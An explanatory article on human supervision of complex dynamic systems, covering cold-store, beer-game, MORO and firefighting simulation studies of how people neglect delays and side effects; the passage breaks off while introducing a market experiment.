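# Why people supervising complex dynamic systems neglect delayed effects and side effects

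## What supervising a complex dynamic system involves

A complex dynamic system has many linked variables and changes over time even when nobody acts on it. Examples include power stations, chemical plants, companies and forest fires. The people in charge of such systems often set targets, watch, and step in when something seems wrong, rather than steering from moment to moment. They tend to neglect delayed effects, which appear some time after the action that caused them, and side effects, which change something other than what the action was meant to change. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people cope with such systems, mostly by giving them a simulated one to run. Engineers have looked at the same difficulties in control rooms and accident records.

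### Supervisory control

Engineers use the term supervisory control for watching a largely automatic process and stepping in when needed, rather than steering it continuously. Home heating is a small example. *Thinking in Systems* (2015) uses the thermostat as its example of an automatic loop. The furnace comes on when the room falls below the set temperature, say 18°C, and goes off when the room is warm again. The heat in the room is a stock, or accumulated amount. The heat coming from the furnace and the heat escaping through the walls are flows, the rates at which the stock fills or drains. The thermostat controls the furnace, and the person who chose 18°C supervises the system, for example by noticing one night that the room is not warming up.

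Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, reported on a workshop of nine experts for the US National Research Council. They compared supervising a system to managing staff: the supervisor gives general directives, and the subordinates work out the details and send back summaries. Their simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button, which overrides the automatic closing. A nuclear power plant is at the other end of the range. Its automatic safeguards respond to extreme faults, while people take the follow-up actions and handle less threatening failures entirely themselves. The description also fits people who oversee AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out many-step tasks with little human input. The supervisor may read all or part of the trajectory, the full record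 of the agent's steps on one task.

Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that automation may expand the operator's problems instead of removing them when it leaves people responsible for abnormal conditions. Sheridan and Hennessy described two opposite failures. Some operators intervene too seldom or too weakly, for instance because the system has always done well in the past. Checking an automatic system too little because it usually works is usually called automation complacency. Other operators intervene so often or so forcefully that they make the system unstable. When feedback is slow, an operator may not know how large a correction should be.

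### What makes a system hard to supervise

A shower with a slow mixer tap shows most of the difficulties. The water feels cold, so the bather turns the tap towards hot. Nothing happens at first because the hot water needs time to get around the pipes, as *The shower equation* (Budd, 2021) explains. The bather turns the tap further, and some seconds later the effects of both turns arrive together. The hot water still travelling through the pipes is the supply line, the general term for actions already taken whose effects have not yet arrived, such as goods a warehouse has ordered but not received. A separate quantity, the time constant, measures how slowly the temperature climbs once the hot water has begun to arrive. *World of Showers*, a chapter of a textbook on business simulation, describes the common outcome as repeated overshoot and undershoot. Its section *Redesigning Your World of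 Showers* moves the example to a hotel where the rooms share a supply of hot water and the guests do not know it. A guest who takes more hot water leaves less for another, whose own correction then upsets the first guest's shower.

*Solving Complex Problems*, a chapter by the German psychologist Funke, lists six features of a complex problem, and the hotel has nearly all of them. There are more variables than one person can attend to. The variables are linked, so a change in one alters others and the full consequences are hard to foresee. The situation changes without intervention, sometimes getting worse while the person is still thinking. Some states are hidden, as when the bather feels the water at the shower head and has to infer what is in the pipe. Effects arrive late. Goals can conflict, as for a manager who wants high profits but has to pay high wages to find good workers. The same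 system may require both immediate action, because the situation is getting worse, and patience, because effects are delayed.

The number of variables alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Gonzalez (2025), in *Complex Problem Solving and Dynamic Decision Making*, separates structural complexity, which includes the number of elements, from dynamic complexity, which comes from how actions and their effects relate over time, including the lags between them. A task with a simple structure can still have high dynamic complexity, as the single shower does.

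A system small enough to calculate by hand makes the point more exactly. Funke (2001), in *Dynamic systems as tools for analysing human judgement*, gives one with four variables. The participant can set A and B and tries to control Y and Z:

Y(t+1) = 2·A(t)

Z(t+1) = 3·A(t) − 2·B(t) + 0.5·Y(t) + 0.9·Z(t)

Here t counts the periods. A has a main effect on Z, with weight 3, and a side effect on Y, with weight 2. Y in turn affects Z, so part of A's influence on Z arrives a period late. Left alone, Z loses a tenth of its value each period. Suppose everything starts at zero and a participant who wants Z to reach 30 sets A to 10 for one period and then back to 0. In the next period Z is at 30 and Y at 20, and the goal appears to have been met. One period later Z is at 37, because 27 remain from its previous value and Y has added 10. Z then falls by a tenth per period, so its time constant, the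 time it takes to fall to a little over a third of its peak, is between nine and ten periods. Participants in such experiments do not see the equations and have to work out the structure by trying things.

Operators form a mental model, a working idea of how the system's parts affect one another. This model can differ from the real system, and it is difficult to measure. Sheridan and Hennessy noted that operators may be unable to describe their mental models, or may describe one thing and do another. They suggested asking the operator how likely each response of the system is after each possible action, then comparing the answers with what happens. An operator who makes many confident predictions that turn out wrong needs better training or better information.

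### The supervisor's cycle

*Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making* (Dörner and Güss, 2022) divides problem solving into six steps. Supervisors' recurring errors fit into these steps roughly as follows.

| Step | What the supervisor does | Error at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice a problem | Realises that something needs attention | Automation complacency |
| 2. Set goals | Decides what to achieve and balances conflicting aims | Chasing the most visible problem |
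| 3. Gather information | Builds a mental model of the situation | Judging from the current reading and ignoring how the present state came about |
| 4. Predict | Considers causes and likely developments | Overlooking side effects |
| 5. Act | Compares possible measures, chooses and carries them out | Correcting again before the first correction has worked; cognitive lock-up, which means staying with one fault or task while others that need attention go unattended |
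| 6. Review | Checks the result and the supervisor's own part in it | Ballistic action, Dörner's term for launching a measure and then neither following it up nor adjusting it |

People move back and forth between the steps in no fixed order, and an error may start at an earlier step than the one where it appears. The second turn of the shower tap, for example, is an action that results from a forecast that left out the supply line. Dörner and Güss found that people disregarded change over time at several steps, including noticing, goal setting and prediction.

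For supervisory control, Sheridan and Hennessy described a similar cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning. They added that monitoring and small adjustments follow each other at very short intervals, while learning feeds back into planning only at long ones. A supervisor therefore has many more chances to practise adjusting than reviewing.

### Microworlds and accident reports

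Researchers can study these errors by analysing accidents, which involve real stakes and real complexity that no laboratory can fully reproduce, but Dörner and Güss see two weaknesses in this approach. The first is outcome sampling, in which the analyst starts with a bad result and looks backwards for the errors that led to it. In the Chernobyl accident of 1986, for example, operators let the reactor fall below 10 per cent of its capacity, where it is unstable, and went ahead with a planned test anyway. One reason, in their account, was that people had probably broken safety rules before without harm. Such occasions produce no accident reports, so an analyst who looks only at accidents cannot tell how often the same decision ends well. Sound decisions can also end badly. The second weakness is hindsight bias. Once people know the outcome, the strategy that led to it seems easy to identify,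 even if the outcome was hard to foresee at the time.

Operators' decisions during accidents are also hard to study in practice. Sheridan and Hennessy cite a 1981 study of nuclear plant failures by Pew and colleagues, who had access to only four major events. Although the accident reports were reasonably complete, capturing and analysing the decisions in each event took nearly 120 hours. Standard reports often lack the necessary data, and operators' memories can be biased.

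A microworld is a computer simulation of a town, tribe, plant or fire that a participant runs while researchers record every decision. The participant reads the instructions, takes on a role, looks for information, plans and decides. The program then calculates the consequences and adds some events the participant didn't cause, and the participant faces the new situation. One of the best-known early microworlds was Lohhausen, a small town with more than 2,000 variables. Participants governed it as mayor for ten simulated years (Dörner and Funke, 2017, *Complex Problem Solving*).

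Simulations have considerable advantages over accident reports. Researchers observe decisions before anyone knows how the run will end, and they see successful runs as well as failures. They can also give many people the same starting situation and create rare emergencies whenever they want.

The method has drawbacks, though. Sheridan and Hennessy warned that people may react differently to emergencies in a simulator because they are no longer rare there, and that participants may not take a game seriously. They also doubted that students can stand in for professionals in studies of decision making. They quote an estimate that people need at least 100 to 400 hours of experience to develop typical control strategies, whereas participants in Dörner and Güss's simulations needed 5 to 20 minutes to learn the task. This gap is a serious reason for caution in applying the results to routine supervision.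 It probably matters less for emergencies, which in complex plants are rare and differ from one another, so even an experienced operator has little directly relevant practice.

Buchner (1995), in *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving*, objected that the large, lifelike microworlds have largely unknown properties and are hard to manipulate experimentally. Funke added that results from such different tasks are hard to compare, because a finding may come from the experimenter's manipulation or from some peculiarity of the simulation. Small systems with known equations avoid these problems. But Dörner and Funke argue that if the task becomes too simple, the behaviour that made complex problems interesting no longer appears. Large microworlds are therefore useful for finding out which errors people make, while small ones are better for testing whether a delay or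 a hidden link is the cause.

### An example: 24 errors in three simulations

The 2022 study by Dörner and Güss belongs to the first kind. It used three microworlds with different demands.

In CHOCO FINE the participant heads a chocolate company in Vienna for 12 to 24 simulated months and tries to raise profit and market share. The main difficulty is too much information, as the program has over 1,000 variables. It includes eight kinds of chocolate, six machines and 23 city districts, and each district has its own market shares for six competing manufacturers.

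In the MORO simulation, participants play a development aid worker for about 500 semi-nomads at the southern edge of the Sahel. They have 20 simulated years to improve the semi-nomads' living conditions, using borrowed money for wells, fertiliser, a field hospital or the cattle trade. There are only 65 variables, but the links between them are hidden and many effects come late. Participants have to think of measures themselves, without a list to choose from. Disasters build up slowly, as when wells draw down the groundwater or a growing herd eats the pasture bare.

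WINFIRE is the smallest and fastest, with 30 variables and about 15 minutes of play. A fire-fighting commander sends trucks and helicopters to protect towns and forest. Nobody knows where the next fire will start, the wind changes, and the units need time to arrive.

Seventy-five German and Austrian managers, who attended five training programmes, worked in groups on MORO, CHOCO FINE or both. In addition, 535 students from Brazil, Germany, India, the Philippines and the United States played WINFIRE individually, and 114 German and US students played MORO individually. The researchers watched and took notes, and the WINFIRE players thought aloud. Dörner and Güss used these observations to list 24 errors, each with one example, a reason for calling it an error and a likely cause. Four of the errors concern noticing problems, two goals, three information, six prediction, seven planning and action,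 and two review.

These numbers count kinds of error. Dörner and Güss did not measure how often each error occurred, or whether managers made it more often than students. They compare their approach to that of an ethnographer who observes and describes, and they leave counting to later research. The list also depends on their own judgement of what was an error and why it happened; they trace most errors to a wish to feel competent. Some hindsight is involved too, since several examples are convincing largely because things then went wrong, and the researchers knew far more about the simulations than the players did. Their framework does not focus on hierarchies, working conditions or culture, which matter in any real control room.

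In *Strategies, tactics, and errors in dynamic decision making in an Asian sample* (Güss, Tuason and Orduña, 2015), experimenters observed people playing the WINFIRE simulation and assessed their errors. These errors predicted success and failure and decreased over time.

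## Delayed effects: correcting again before the first correction has worked

The bather with the slow mixer tap turned it again because the first turn had not yet taken effect. Reichert-Lieberknecht and Dörner (1987), in *Heurismen beim Umgang mit einem "einfachen" dynamischen System*, studied how people handle such a delay when they have only one control to operate and one value to keep steady.

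### The cold-storage depot

The participant plays the manager of a supermarket whose cold store has lost its automatic control. The manager can still influence the cooling with a dial and read the temperature on a thermometer. Higher settings generally make the store warmer, but the numbers on the dial do not match the thermometer's, and the manager has to work out the relationship before the food spoils.

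In *Transfer beim Umgang mit einem einfachen dynamischen System*, Andresen and Schmid see the same kind of delay in treating blood pressure with drugs, controlling blood sugar with insulin and steering an economy through interest rates.

Funke gives the equations:

r(t) = r(t−1) + 0.1·(s(t) − r(t−1)) − q(t−1)

q(t) = 0.3·(r(t−v) − u(t))

Here r is the temperature in the depot, s the temperature outside, u the dial setting, v the delay and q the amount of cooling. In each step, the depot's temperature moves a tenth of the way towards the outside temperature and drops by the amount of cooling. The cooling depends on the gap between the dial setting and the depot's temperature v steps ago. Turning the dial therefore changes the cooling quickly, but the machine still responds to an outdated temperature. It keeps cooling strongly when the depot is already cold, and barely cools when the depot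 has warmed up again.

Suppose it is 20°C outside, the target is 4°C and the delay is three steps. The depot stays at 4°C only if the cooling removes as much heat as leaks in, so 0.1·(20 − 4) must equal 0.3·(4 − u), which gives a dial setting u of about −1.33. Suppose also that the depot has been steady at 12°C, with the dial at about 9.33.

One manager happens to know the right setting, turns the dial to −1.33 and leaves it there. Another does not know it, and at every reading turns the dial down by one unit for each degree the depot is too warm, or up by one unit for each degree it is too cold. The equations give these temperatures:

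| Reading | 0 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial set to −1.33 and left alone | 12.0 | −0.1 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| Dial turned again at every reading | 12.0 | −1.5 | 12.0 | −6.2 | 16.6 |

When the dial is left alone, the temperature swings shrink, and from the 22nd reading onwards the temperature stays within 0.6 degrees of the target. Under the other manager, the swings keep growing. By the time the depot first passes 4°C, that manager has turned the dial to about −6, far below the setting that would hold the depot at 4°C.

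The damage comes from adding a new correction to earlier ones whose effects have not yet shown. The second manager's rule would work well if the manager waited for the depot to settle after each turn of the dial. The first turn, 8 units down, would bring the depot to 6°C, the second, of 2 units, to 4.5°C, and the third to about 4.1°C. Frequent adjustment does no harm in itself. A manager who knew about the −1.33, and at each reading set the dial one unit below it for every degree of excess warmth, would steady the depot slightly sooner than one who left the dial alone.

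Even a patient manager faces a difficulty, because the correct setting also takes the depot more than four degrees below the target at first. Someone who watches the temperature fall past 4°C has good reason to think that the setting is wrong, and will naturally want to change it.

In one study with the depot, 54 students each made 100 interventions, and about one in five ran it successfully. According to Funke, the delay was the main difficulty. Some students recognised the delay and planned ahead, while others changed the dial as soon as they saw a new reading. Some of the successful students could not state the rules they were using, so a supervisor who controls a process well may not be able to tell a successor how long to wait.

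Güss and Dörner repeated the task in five countries and found a similar success rate of about 20 per cent (*Cultural differences in dynamic decision-making strategies in a non-linear, time-delayed task*, 2011). Participants who adapted to the delay did best, and those who swung the dial between extremes did worst. German and US participants adapted more often, while Brazilian, Filipino and Indian participants more often swung the dial between extremes. These differences remained after controlling for age, gender, computer experience and intelligence.

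Professionals who operate complex machines might do better than students. *Dynamic decision-making of airline pilots in low-fidelity simulation* (2020) reports on 478 pilots of large passenger aircraft who tried the task for eight minutes during routine training, without having seen it before. Four coders, two of them pilots, used graphs of each session to sort the participants by strategy. Participants succeeded if they kept the temperature between 3.6 and 4.4°C at the end of the session.

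| Strategy | What the pilot did | Pilots | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptor | Watched the temperature, waited, then made gradual counterbalancing changes | 143 | 116 |
| Cautious | Kept making small changes, sometimes until the end | 169 | 19 |
| Changer | Began with large changes, then switched to another approach | 52 | 7 |
| Oscillator | Moved the control between its extremes throughout | 17 | 0 |
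| No agreed strategy | Fitted none of the four patterns clearly | 97 | 44 |

Of the pilots, 61 per cent missed the target range. The cautious group is the most instructive for supervision because most of its members failed even though they avoided violent corrections. Even small corrections can come too often for a person to see the effect of any one of them.

However, the link between strategy and success partly results from how the study classified operators. The coders saw the temperature curve as well as the control movements, and an adaptor was defined as someone who reached the target early and kept to it. The study is therefore stronger evidence that many experienced operators struggle with an unfamiliar delay than that waiting alone makes them succeed. Oscillators had spent fewer years in aviation than adaptors, but there were only 17 of them.

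None of these studies varied the delay itself, so something else about the depot could in principle have caused the trouble. Funke varied the delay in an experiment with a small simulated ecosystem, in which participants used poison, pest-eating animals and fertiliser to control insects, leaves and water pollution. They explored the system for four rounds and had to reach a set goal in the fifth. The degree of delay had a large effect on how well participants understood the system and how close they came to the goal, although the number of links between the variables mattered more.

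### The beer distribution game

The participant's earlier corrections are hard to see in the depot but can be counted in a warehouse, where the goods on order form a supply line that anyone can write down. If people went wrong only because they could not see what was on its way, a list of outstanding orders should help them.

Sterman (1987) tested this in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* with the beer distribution game, a board game developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to teach management students. Four players form a supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Every week, each player receives orders from the next player down the chain, ships what is in stock and decides how much to order from the next player up. The factory brews its own beer instead of ordering it. An order takes three to four weeks to arrive at best, and longer if the supplier has run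 out.

Each case in stock costs a team 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer costs a dollar. Players wager a dollar each, and the team with the lowest total cost wins the pot. They may not talk to one another or share inventory information, and only the retailer sees how much customers order. Customers order four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

The teams nevertheless produced large swings. Stocks ran out along the chain, players raised their orders, and the beer arrived after the shortage had passed. Backlogs peaked at an average of 35 cases, usually between weeks 20 and 25, and stocks peaked about five weeks later at an average of 40 cases. The swings in orders grew along the chain toward the factory. Customers had raised their weekly orders by four cases, but the factory's orders rose on average from 4 to a peak of 32.

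The average team had costs of $2,028. Sterman's best result with a simple ordering rule, using only information available to the players, was $204. A better strategy might have lowered costs further, so the tenfold difference probably understates how far the teams were from the best possible play.

Sterman then asked what rule would reproduce the players' decisions. He proposed that people start from the orders they expect to receive, which serve as an anchor, and adjust for any shortage or surplus. In symbols:

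O(t) = max{0, L(t) + α·[S′ − S(t) − β·SL(t)]}

O is the new order, which cannot be negative. L is the demand the player expects, S the current inventory and SL the supply line. S′ is a target that combines the desired inventory with an allowance for goods on order. The weight α is the share of the gap the player tries to close each week. The weight β is the share of the supply line the player considers, so at 1 the player counts every case on order, and at 0 the player ignores those cases until they arrive.

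Sterman estimated the values of α and β that best fitted each of 44 players' actual orders. The average α was 0.26. The average β was 0.34, so a typical player ordered as if two thirds of the outstanding beer did not exist. Only five players took account of more than two thirds of it. Under this rule, costs are lowest when both weights are 1. A player who counts everything on order can try to close the whole gap at once, because the next order will take this one into account.

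At the other extreme, the factory manager of a team called Grizzly added 65% of any stock shortfall to each week's order (α = 0.65) and took no account of cases already on order (β = 0). If the factory were 30 cases short, this player would order about 20 cases on top of expected demand. Because nothing arrives for three weeks, the player would do the same in the second and third weeks, and nearly 60 extra cases would then be on their way to fill a gap of 30. In the actual game, Grizzly's factory orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and its stock later reached 69 cases while the distributor was ordering only about five a week.

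The factory manager on another team, Suds, faced a distributor whose orders rose even further, to 50 cases in one week. This manager counted the whole supply line and tried to close about a third of the gap each week. The factory's orders began to fall before its backlog peaked, because enough beer was already on the way. The orders the manager placed varied less than the orders the factory received, so the manager damped the swings instead of amplifying them.

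The rule accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in a player's orders on average, which is a good fit for decisions made under time pressure. This does not show that anyone worked through the formula, and Sterman did not suggest that they did. The data are weakened by the loss of 37 of the 48 games, which he discarded because players had made accounting errors in their handwritten records. The discarded games tended to have the largest swings, so the remaining players were, if anything, better than average.

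After the game, Sterman asked the players to draw what they thought customer demand had been. Most drew it rising to a peak of between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsing. Many were shocked to learn that demand had risen once and then stayed constant, and some refused to believe it. Players who blamed the customers also concluded that they needed better forecasts. Sterman replied that even a perfect forecast would not stop someone who ignores the supply line from ordering too much.

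He also argued that people use this rule, even though it serves them badly, because it is easy to apply, requires no knowledge of the wider system and eventually corrects its own mistakes. It causes no trouble where effects are immediate. A person hammering in a nail can look at the nail, strike if it still sticks out and look again. The same procedure in a restaurant would mean ordering another dinner every time the waiter passed, until the first one arrived. Nobody does that, but many people have burned a meal on an electric hob because they forgot how much heat stays in the ring after they switch it off.

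One objection to the beer game is that players cannot see customer demand or know what the other three are planning, so some overordering might be a reasonable precaution against an unreliable supplier. In *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, Sterman removed both uncertainties. Each of 49 participants ran the industry that makes an economy's machinery, alone and without a time limit. The screen always showed all the values, including the machinery ordered but not yet delivered, and participants could graph the whole history before each decision. They included company presidents, economists and MIT students, and many had studied economics or control theory.

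Demand from other industries rose once, from 450 to 500 units, and then stayed constant. The best response restores balance within five periods, but only four of the 49 participants restored it in the roughly 33 periods that remained. Scores measured the mismatch between supply and demand. The average score was 31 times worse than the best possible, and even the most successful participant's was four times worse. In one typical run, capacity rose from 500 units to more than 1,600, although total demand needed to grow by only a tenth.

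A similar rule fitted the decisions well, but the evidence that participants neglected the supply line is less clear than in the beer game. This rule gives separate weights to the gap in capacity and the gap in the supply line, and these weights averaged 0.55 and 0.40. The supply-line weight was reliably different from zero for only 22 of the 49 participants. A second feature of the game can also mislead participants. An industry that makes machinery needs machinery itself, so each order adds to the demand they are trying to meet. The experiment shows that the swings can occur without hidden information or rival players, but not that neglect of the supply line causes all of them.

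Sterman was cautious about applying the result to real companies. He thought it implausible that individual managers forget they have goods on order. He thought it more likely that, in the real economy, many competitors respond to the same shortage without knowing what the others have ordered or started to build. He noted that markets with long delays and little knowledge of competitors' plans, such as commercial construction and farm commodities, are among the most unstable. US production between 1947 and 1987 also fluctuated more for materials than for consumer goods, as the game would suggest, though such figures can't show how managers made their decisions.

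This suggests a particular danger when several supervisors can correct the same fault. Each may keep a perfect record of their own actions and still overlook most of the supply line (the corrections that have yet to take effect), because other people made them.

### Three kinds of delay

Waiting is the right advice for the depot but would be poor advice for a fire. In *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, Brehmer and Elg distinguish three kinds of delay and argue that the proper response depends on the kind.

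Dead time is the interval between a decision and the moment the system starts to respond. In the shower, this is the time hot water takes to travel through the pipes. They use "time constant" to mean the time a decision needs to take effect, which in firefighting includes the time a crew needs to get going, reach the fire and put it out. An engineer might mean only how gradually a temperature climbs. An information delay is the time between the effect and the moment the decision maker learns of it. For example, a fire may have been out for some time before the crew's report reaches the command post.

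To the person in charge, all three look the same at first, because nothing seems to happen for a while after a decision. But they call for different responses. If a report is late, the problem may already be over, and another correction would then be a mistake. If a crew is still driving, the fire is growing, and the commander has to send enough units for the fire as it will be when they arrive. A commander who sends only what the fire seems to need now does too little, which is the opposite of the beer players' error.

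In Brehmer's earlier experiments with simulated firefighting, people coped fairly well with time constants but had considerable problems with dead time and late reports. In *Achieving what cannot be done*, Brehmer and Nählinder suggest that this may be because participants can watch the units move across the map and fight the fire, but have to infer dead time and late reports. Brehmer and Nählinder wanted to know whether people had really learned the time constants or had just found a crude rule that worked.

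In the first experiment, ten students defended a forest of 324 squares with eight firefighting units. Fires near the base needed one unit. Distant fires needed four, because they would have spread to four squares by the time the units arrived. The students sent an average of 4.2 units to the distant fires, which was about right, but 3.2 to the close ones. They also worked around the delay by spreading their units over the map before a fire broke out, so that every fire would be fairly near one of them.

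The second experiment prevented this by making forty students leave their units where they were until a fire started. The screen also showed what each activity cost. The students now sent as many units to close fires as to distant ones. Over the session this number rose from 1.6 to 2.5, halfway between the one and four units that the two kinds of fire required. The students who lost the least forest sent more units to every fire, but were no better at distinguishing close fires from distant ones. The fire reached the base in 11 per cent of the trials, compared with less than 1 per cent in the first experiment.

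The two experiments can only be compared roughly, because they differed in other ways, including the speed of the simulation. The finding within the second experiment is stronger, since the same students saw both kinds of fire and treated them alike. They seem to have understood that a fire grows while help is on its way, but not by how much. Brehmer and Nählinder suggest that people may understand the general nature of a delay but get the quantities wrong.

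Brehmer and Elg made the quantities as easy as possible by asking 46 students to decide only whether a fire needed one unit or two. The students practised on 60 fires, and after every wrong answer the program demonstrated the right one. For half the students, four out of five practice fires needed two units, and for the other half four out of five needed one. Both groups then judged 30 new fires without feedback, half needing one unit and half needing two.

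The students who had practised mostly on two-unit fires sent two units to 92 per cent of the fires that needed them, but also to 49 per cent of those that needed only one. Brehmer and Elg call this the "better safe than sorry" rule. Sending a second unit unnecessarily is a small waste compared with losing control of a fire that needed two.

Their other group fits this explanation less well. These students sent two units to 16 per cent of the one-unit fires and one unit to 27 per cent of the two-unit fires, so they made the dangerous mistake more often than the wasteful one. They also told the two kinds of fire apart quite well. People probably learned something about the delay, relied partly on what had usually been right during practice, and sometimes sent extra help when unsure. Brehmer and Elg had expected students to rely on frequency alone, and they proposed the safety rule after seeing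 the results.

Overreacting to delay is sensible when doing too much is little worse than doing too little. For example, a fire that receives too many crews still goes out. But in the depot and the beer game, an excessive correction creates the opposite problem, so a supervisor who acts strongly to be safe will cause the next disturbance. It therefore helps to consider what an excessive correction would do before deciding how strongly to act.

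### The practice that helped

Managers, pilots and economists all struggle with delays, but people may still be able to learn to handle them. In *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, Fu and Gonzalez argue that air traffic controllers evidently do learn to manage complex dynamic systems, and that most laboratory participants get only one attempt. Research showing that people misjudge even simple stocks and flows had seemed to support the view that people cannot learn such tasks. Fu and Gonzalez attribute a strong version of this view to Sterman, although his paper on the beer game says only that experience may not lead to rapid improvement.

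They therefore had 20 people play the beer game 20 times. Each game lasted 52 simulated weeks, so each participant placed 1,040 orders. The average cost fell from 372 in the first game to 153 in the eleventh and 91 in the last. Peak stock fell from about 30 cases to fewer than five.

Half of the participants thought aloud during those three games, and their comments give some idea of what they had learned. In the first game they talked mainly about their own stock and the latest orders from the wholesaler. On average, they mentioned the supply line about twice in the first game and between six and seven times in the last. Remarks about planning ahead rose from 0.5 to 7, while remarks about current stock fell from 17 to 5. They had begun to use the supply-line information that Sterman's players had neglected.

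A second experiment suggests that players struggled early on partly because they had to find out which information mattered. Another 20 people played with a screen that showed the supply line and customer demand but left out most of the details about the other firms. Their costs in the first game averaged 218, compared with 372 for the first group. By about the tenth game the two groups had similar costs, and the second group finished at 86.

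These results are good evidence against the claim that people can't learn to control a system with delays, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Before the main games, participants repeated a 20-week training game until they kept their costs and stocks below set limits, which took them 3.4 attempts on average. They always played the distributor, while a computer ran the other three firms and passed demand along without amplifying its swings. The delays stayed the same from game to game.

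Demand also always followed the same order, rising from four cases to eight, returning to four, falling to two and going back to four. Fu and Gonzalez shifted each change by up to two weeks to stop participants memorising the exact dates, but participants could still learn the order. Some of the improvement may therefore come from knowing what customers would do next, and the rise in planning remarks is consistent with that. The study did not include a game with a new pattern of demand or a different delay, which would have separated learning the order of demand from learning to manage delays.

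The practice consisted of many complete runs of the same system, each with a fresh start and a final cost to compare with that of the previous run. The students at the cold-storage depot also made many decisions, but all in one continuous run, where every mistake became part of the situation they faced next. Most supervisors' working experience is closer to that of the depot students. They inherit the effects of earlier corrections, seldom see the same disturbance twice, and can't restart the plant to see what would have happened if they had waited.

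## Side effects: changing one thing in a system of linked parts

The cold-storage depot has one dial and one temperature, so a badly timed correction disturbs only what the manager was trying to control. In most real systems, an action also changes things the supervisor wasn't thinking about. These side effects are easy to miss even when they happen quickly, because they may occur where nobody is looking.

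### Too many cattle, too few cattle

In the MORO simulation, semi-nomads called the Moros live mainly on millet and cattle. Dörner and Güss describe a team that skipped any discussion of goals and went straight to two problems mentioned in the instructions, too little water and a growing number of tsetse flies. The team drilled deep wells and hired a company to spray insecticide.

Both measures worked. With more water and fewer of the flies that endanger cattle, the herd grew. The larger herd needed more grass and eventually ate all of it, which destroyed the vegetation permanently and left the cattle without food. The wells could also have drawn down the groundwater.

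Thirst and disease had probably been keeping the herd small enough for the pasture. The wells and the spraying were reasonable measures, but they removed these limits, so someone also had to control the herd's size, for instance by selling more animals each year as it grew.

Another team made the opposite mistake. They reasoned that a herd grows by 25 per cent a year, so 1,000 cattle would produce 250 new ones, easily covering the 150 the Moros slaughter each year. They sold every animal above 1,000 and at first earned a lot of money.

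Their calculation left out three links. A herd's growth depends on the age of its animals, and a herd of young cattle doesn't grow. Sleeping sickness kills many cattle each year. The Moro population was growing, so the number of cattle slaughtered would rise too.

These links affect how large the herd must be to withstand the yearly slaughter. A herd holds steady when its net growth equals the number slaughtered, so the smallest safe herd is the yearly slaughter divided by the net growth rate. On the team's figures this is 150 / 0.25, or 600 animals, so a herd of 1,000 is well above the minimum. But if young animals and disease bring net growth down to 10 per cent, the smallest safe herd is 1,500, and a herd of 1,000 shrinks to 950 after one year, 895 after two and about 835 after three. The losses grow each year because the Moros keep slaughtering 150 animals from a smaller herd, and a growing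 population would speed up the decline.

In the simulation the herd did fall steeply, and the team had to spend a lot of money to bring it back to the about 2,800 animals needed. A herd of that size can supply 150 animals a year with net growth of only 5.4 per cent, roughly a fifth of what the team had assumed.

Participants could ask the experimenter about 45 variables, including the number of cattle and the groundwater level, and could have background texts on cattle breeding read to them. But they had to think of the questions first, and a team that believes it has already worked out the answer has little reason to ask.

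Dörner's earlier microworld Tanaland, set in an invented region of East Africa, produced a similar pattern in the 1970s. Participants improved the food supply and medical care, the population grew, and famine often followed when food production could not keep up.

### Experiments that varied the links

We can't tell from individual cases like these whether the links caused the failure, because MORO is difficult in many other ways. Funke tested the effect of such links directly in the experiment with the simulated ecosystem by giving some participants a version with more links between the variables.

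Participants had 28 steps to explore the system before the round that counted. If each of the three controls, such as poison or fertiliser, affected only one of the three outcomes, such as water pollution, there would be three effects to discover. If any control might affect any outcome, and the outcomes might affect one another, there are 15 possible effects to check, nine from controls to outcomes and six among the outcomes. A participant who changes the poison and the fertiliser in the same step can't tell which of them changed the water pollution.

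The links harmed both understanding and control more than the delays did, but this result depends on how many links Funke added and how long the delays were, so it doesn't show that links are harder to deal with in general. Funke also reviews a study by Hussy and Granzow that used a modified moon-landing task. Participants ended further from the target when there were more variables, when the links were nonlinear and when less of the system was visible.

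A side effect can also feed back into the thing a person is trying to control. Diehl (1989), in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, built an experiment around this. The participant ran a factory for 30 periods and tried to keep its stock at a set level. Being off target cost money, and changing the rate of production cost twice as much. Part of sales changed randomly by up to 20 units each period, and the rest depended on the participant's own production.

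Diehl varied the strength of this second link from −0.6 to +0.6. At +0.6, making 10 extra units causes 6 extra sales, so the stock rises by only 4, and a manager who wants 10 more units in stock has to make 25. At −0.6, making 10 extra units reduces sales by 6, so the stock rises by 16, and a manager who wants 10 more in stock has to make only about 6. The effect on sales came either immediately, after two periods, or after four.

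Each participant played all 13 combinations in a different order. Diehl scored each game by dividing the lowest possible cost by the actual cost, so that 1 is perfect play, and adjusted the scores for practice. The average scores were:

| Delay before sales respond | Link −0.6 | Link −0.3 | No link | Link +0.3 | Link +0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Two periods | 0.45 | 0.67 | – | 0.57 | 0.53 |
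| Four periods | 0.44 | 0.55 | – | 0.66 | 0.49 |

The average is 0.70 without a link, 0.61 with a weak one and 0.48 with a strong one. The direction of the link hardly matters. Diehl had told participants the strength and the delay before every game, so they did badly with side effects they knew about. Diehl tentatively suggests that people don't change how they decide enough when the link becomes stronger.

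The length of the delay made no measurable difference, which seems to contradict the research on the depot and the beer game. But only nine people completed the experiment, all of them from MIT, and a real effect could easily go undetected in such a small group. Diehl and Sterman's later experiment with this kind of task found that longer delays made performance worse. Even the effect of the link is less certain than it appears in the table, because it was statistically significant for negative links but not for positive ones.

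### A company that speeds up its own market

Paich and Sterman (1992), in *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, studied the same problem on a larger scale and in a more familiar setting. They asked 122 students, most of them MBA students at MIT with some business experience, to manage a new product for ten simulated years. Every quarter, the students set a price and a target for factory capacity. Capacity took about a year to adjust to the target. A computer ran a competing firm that started from the same position.

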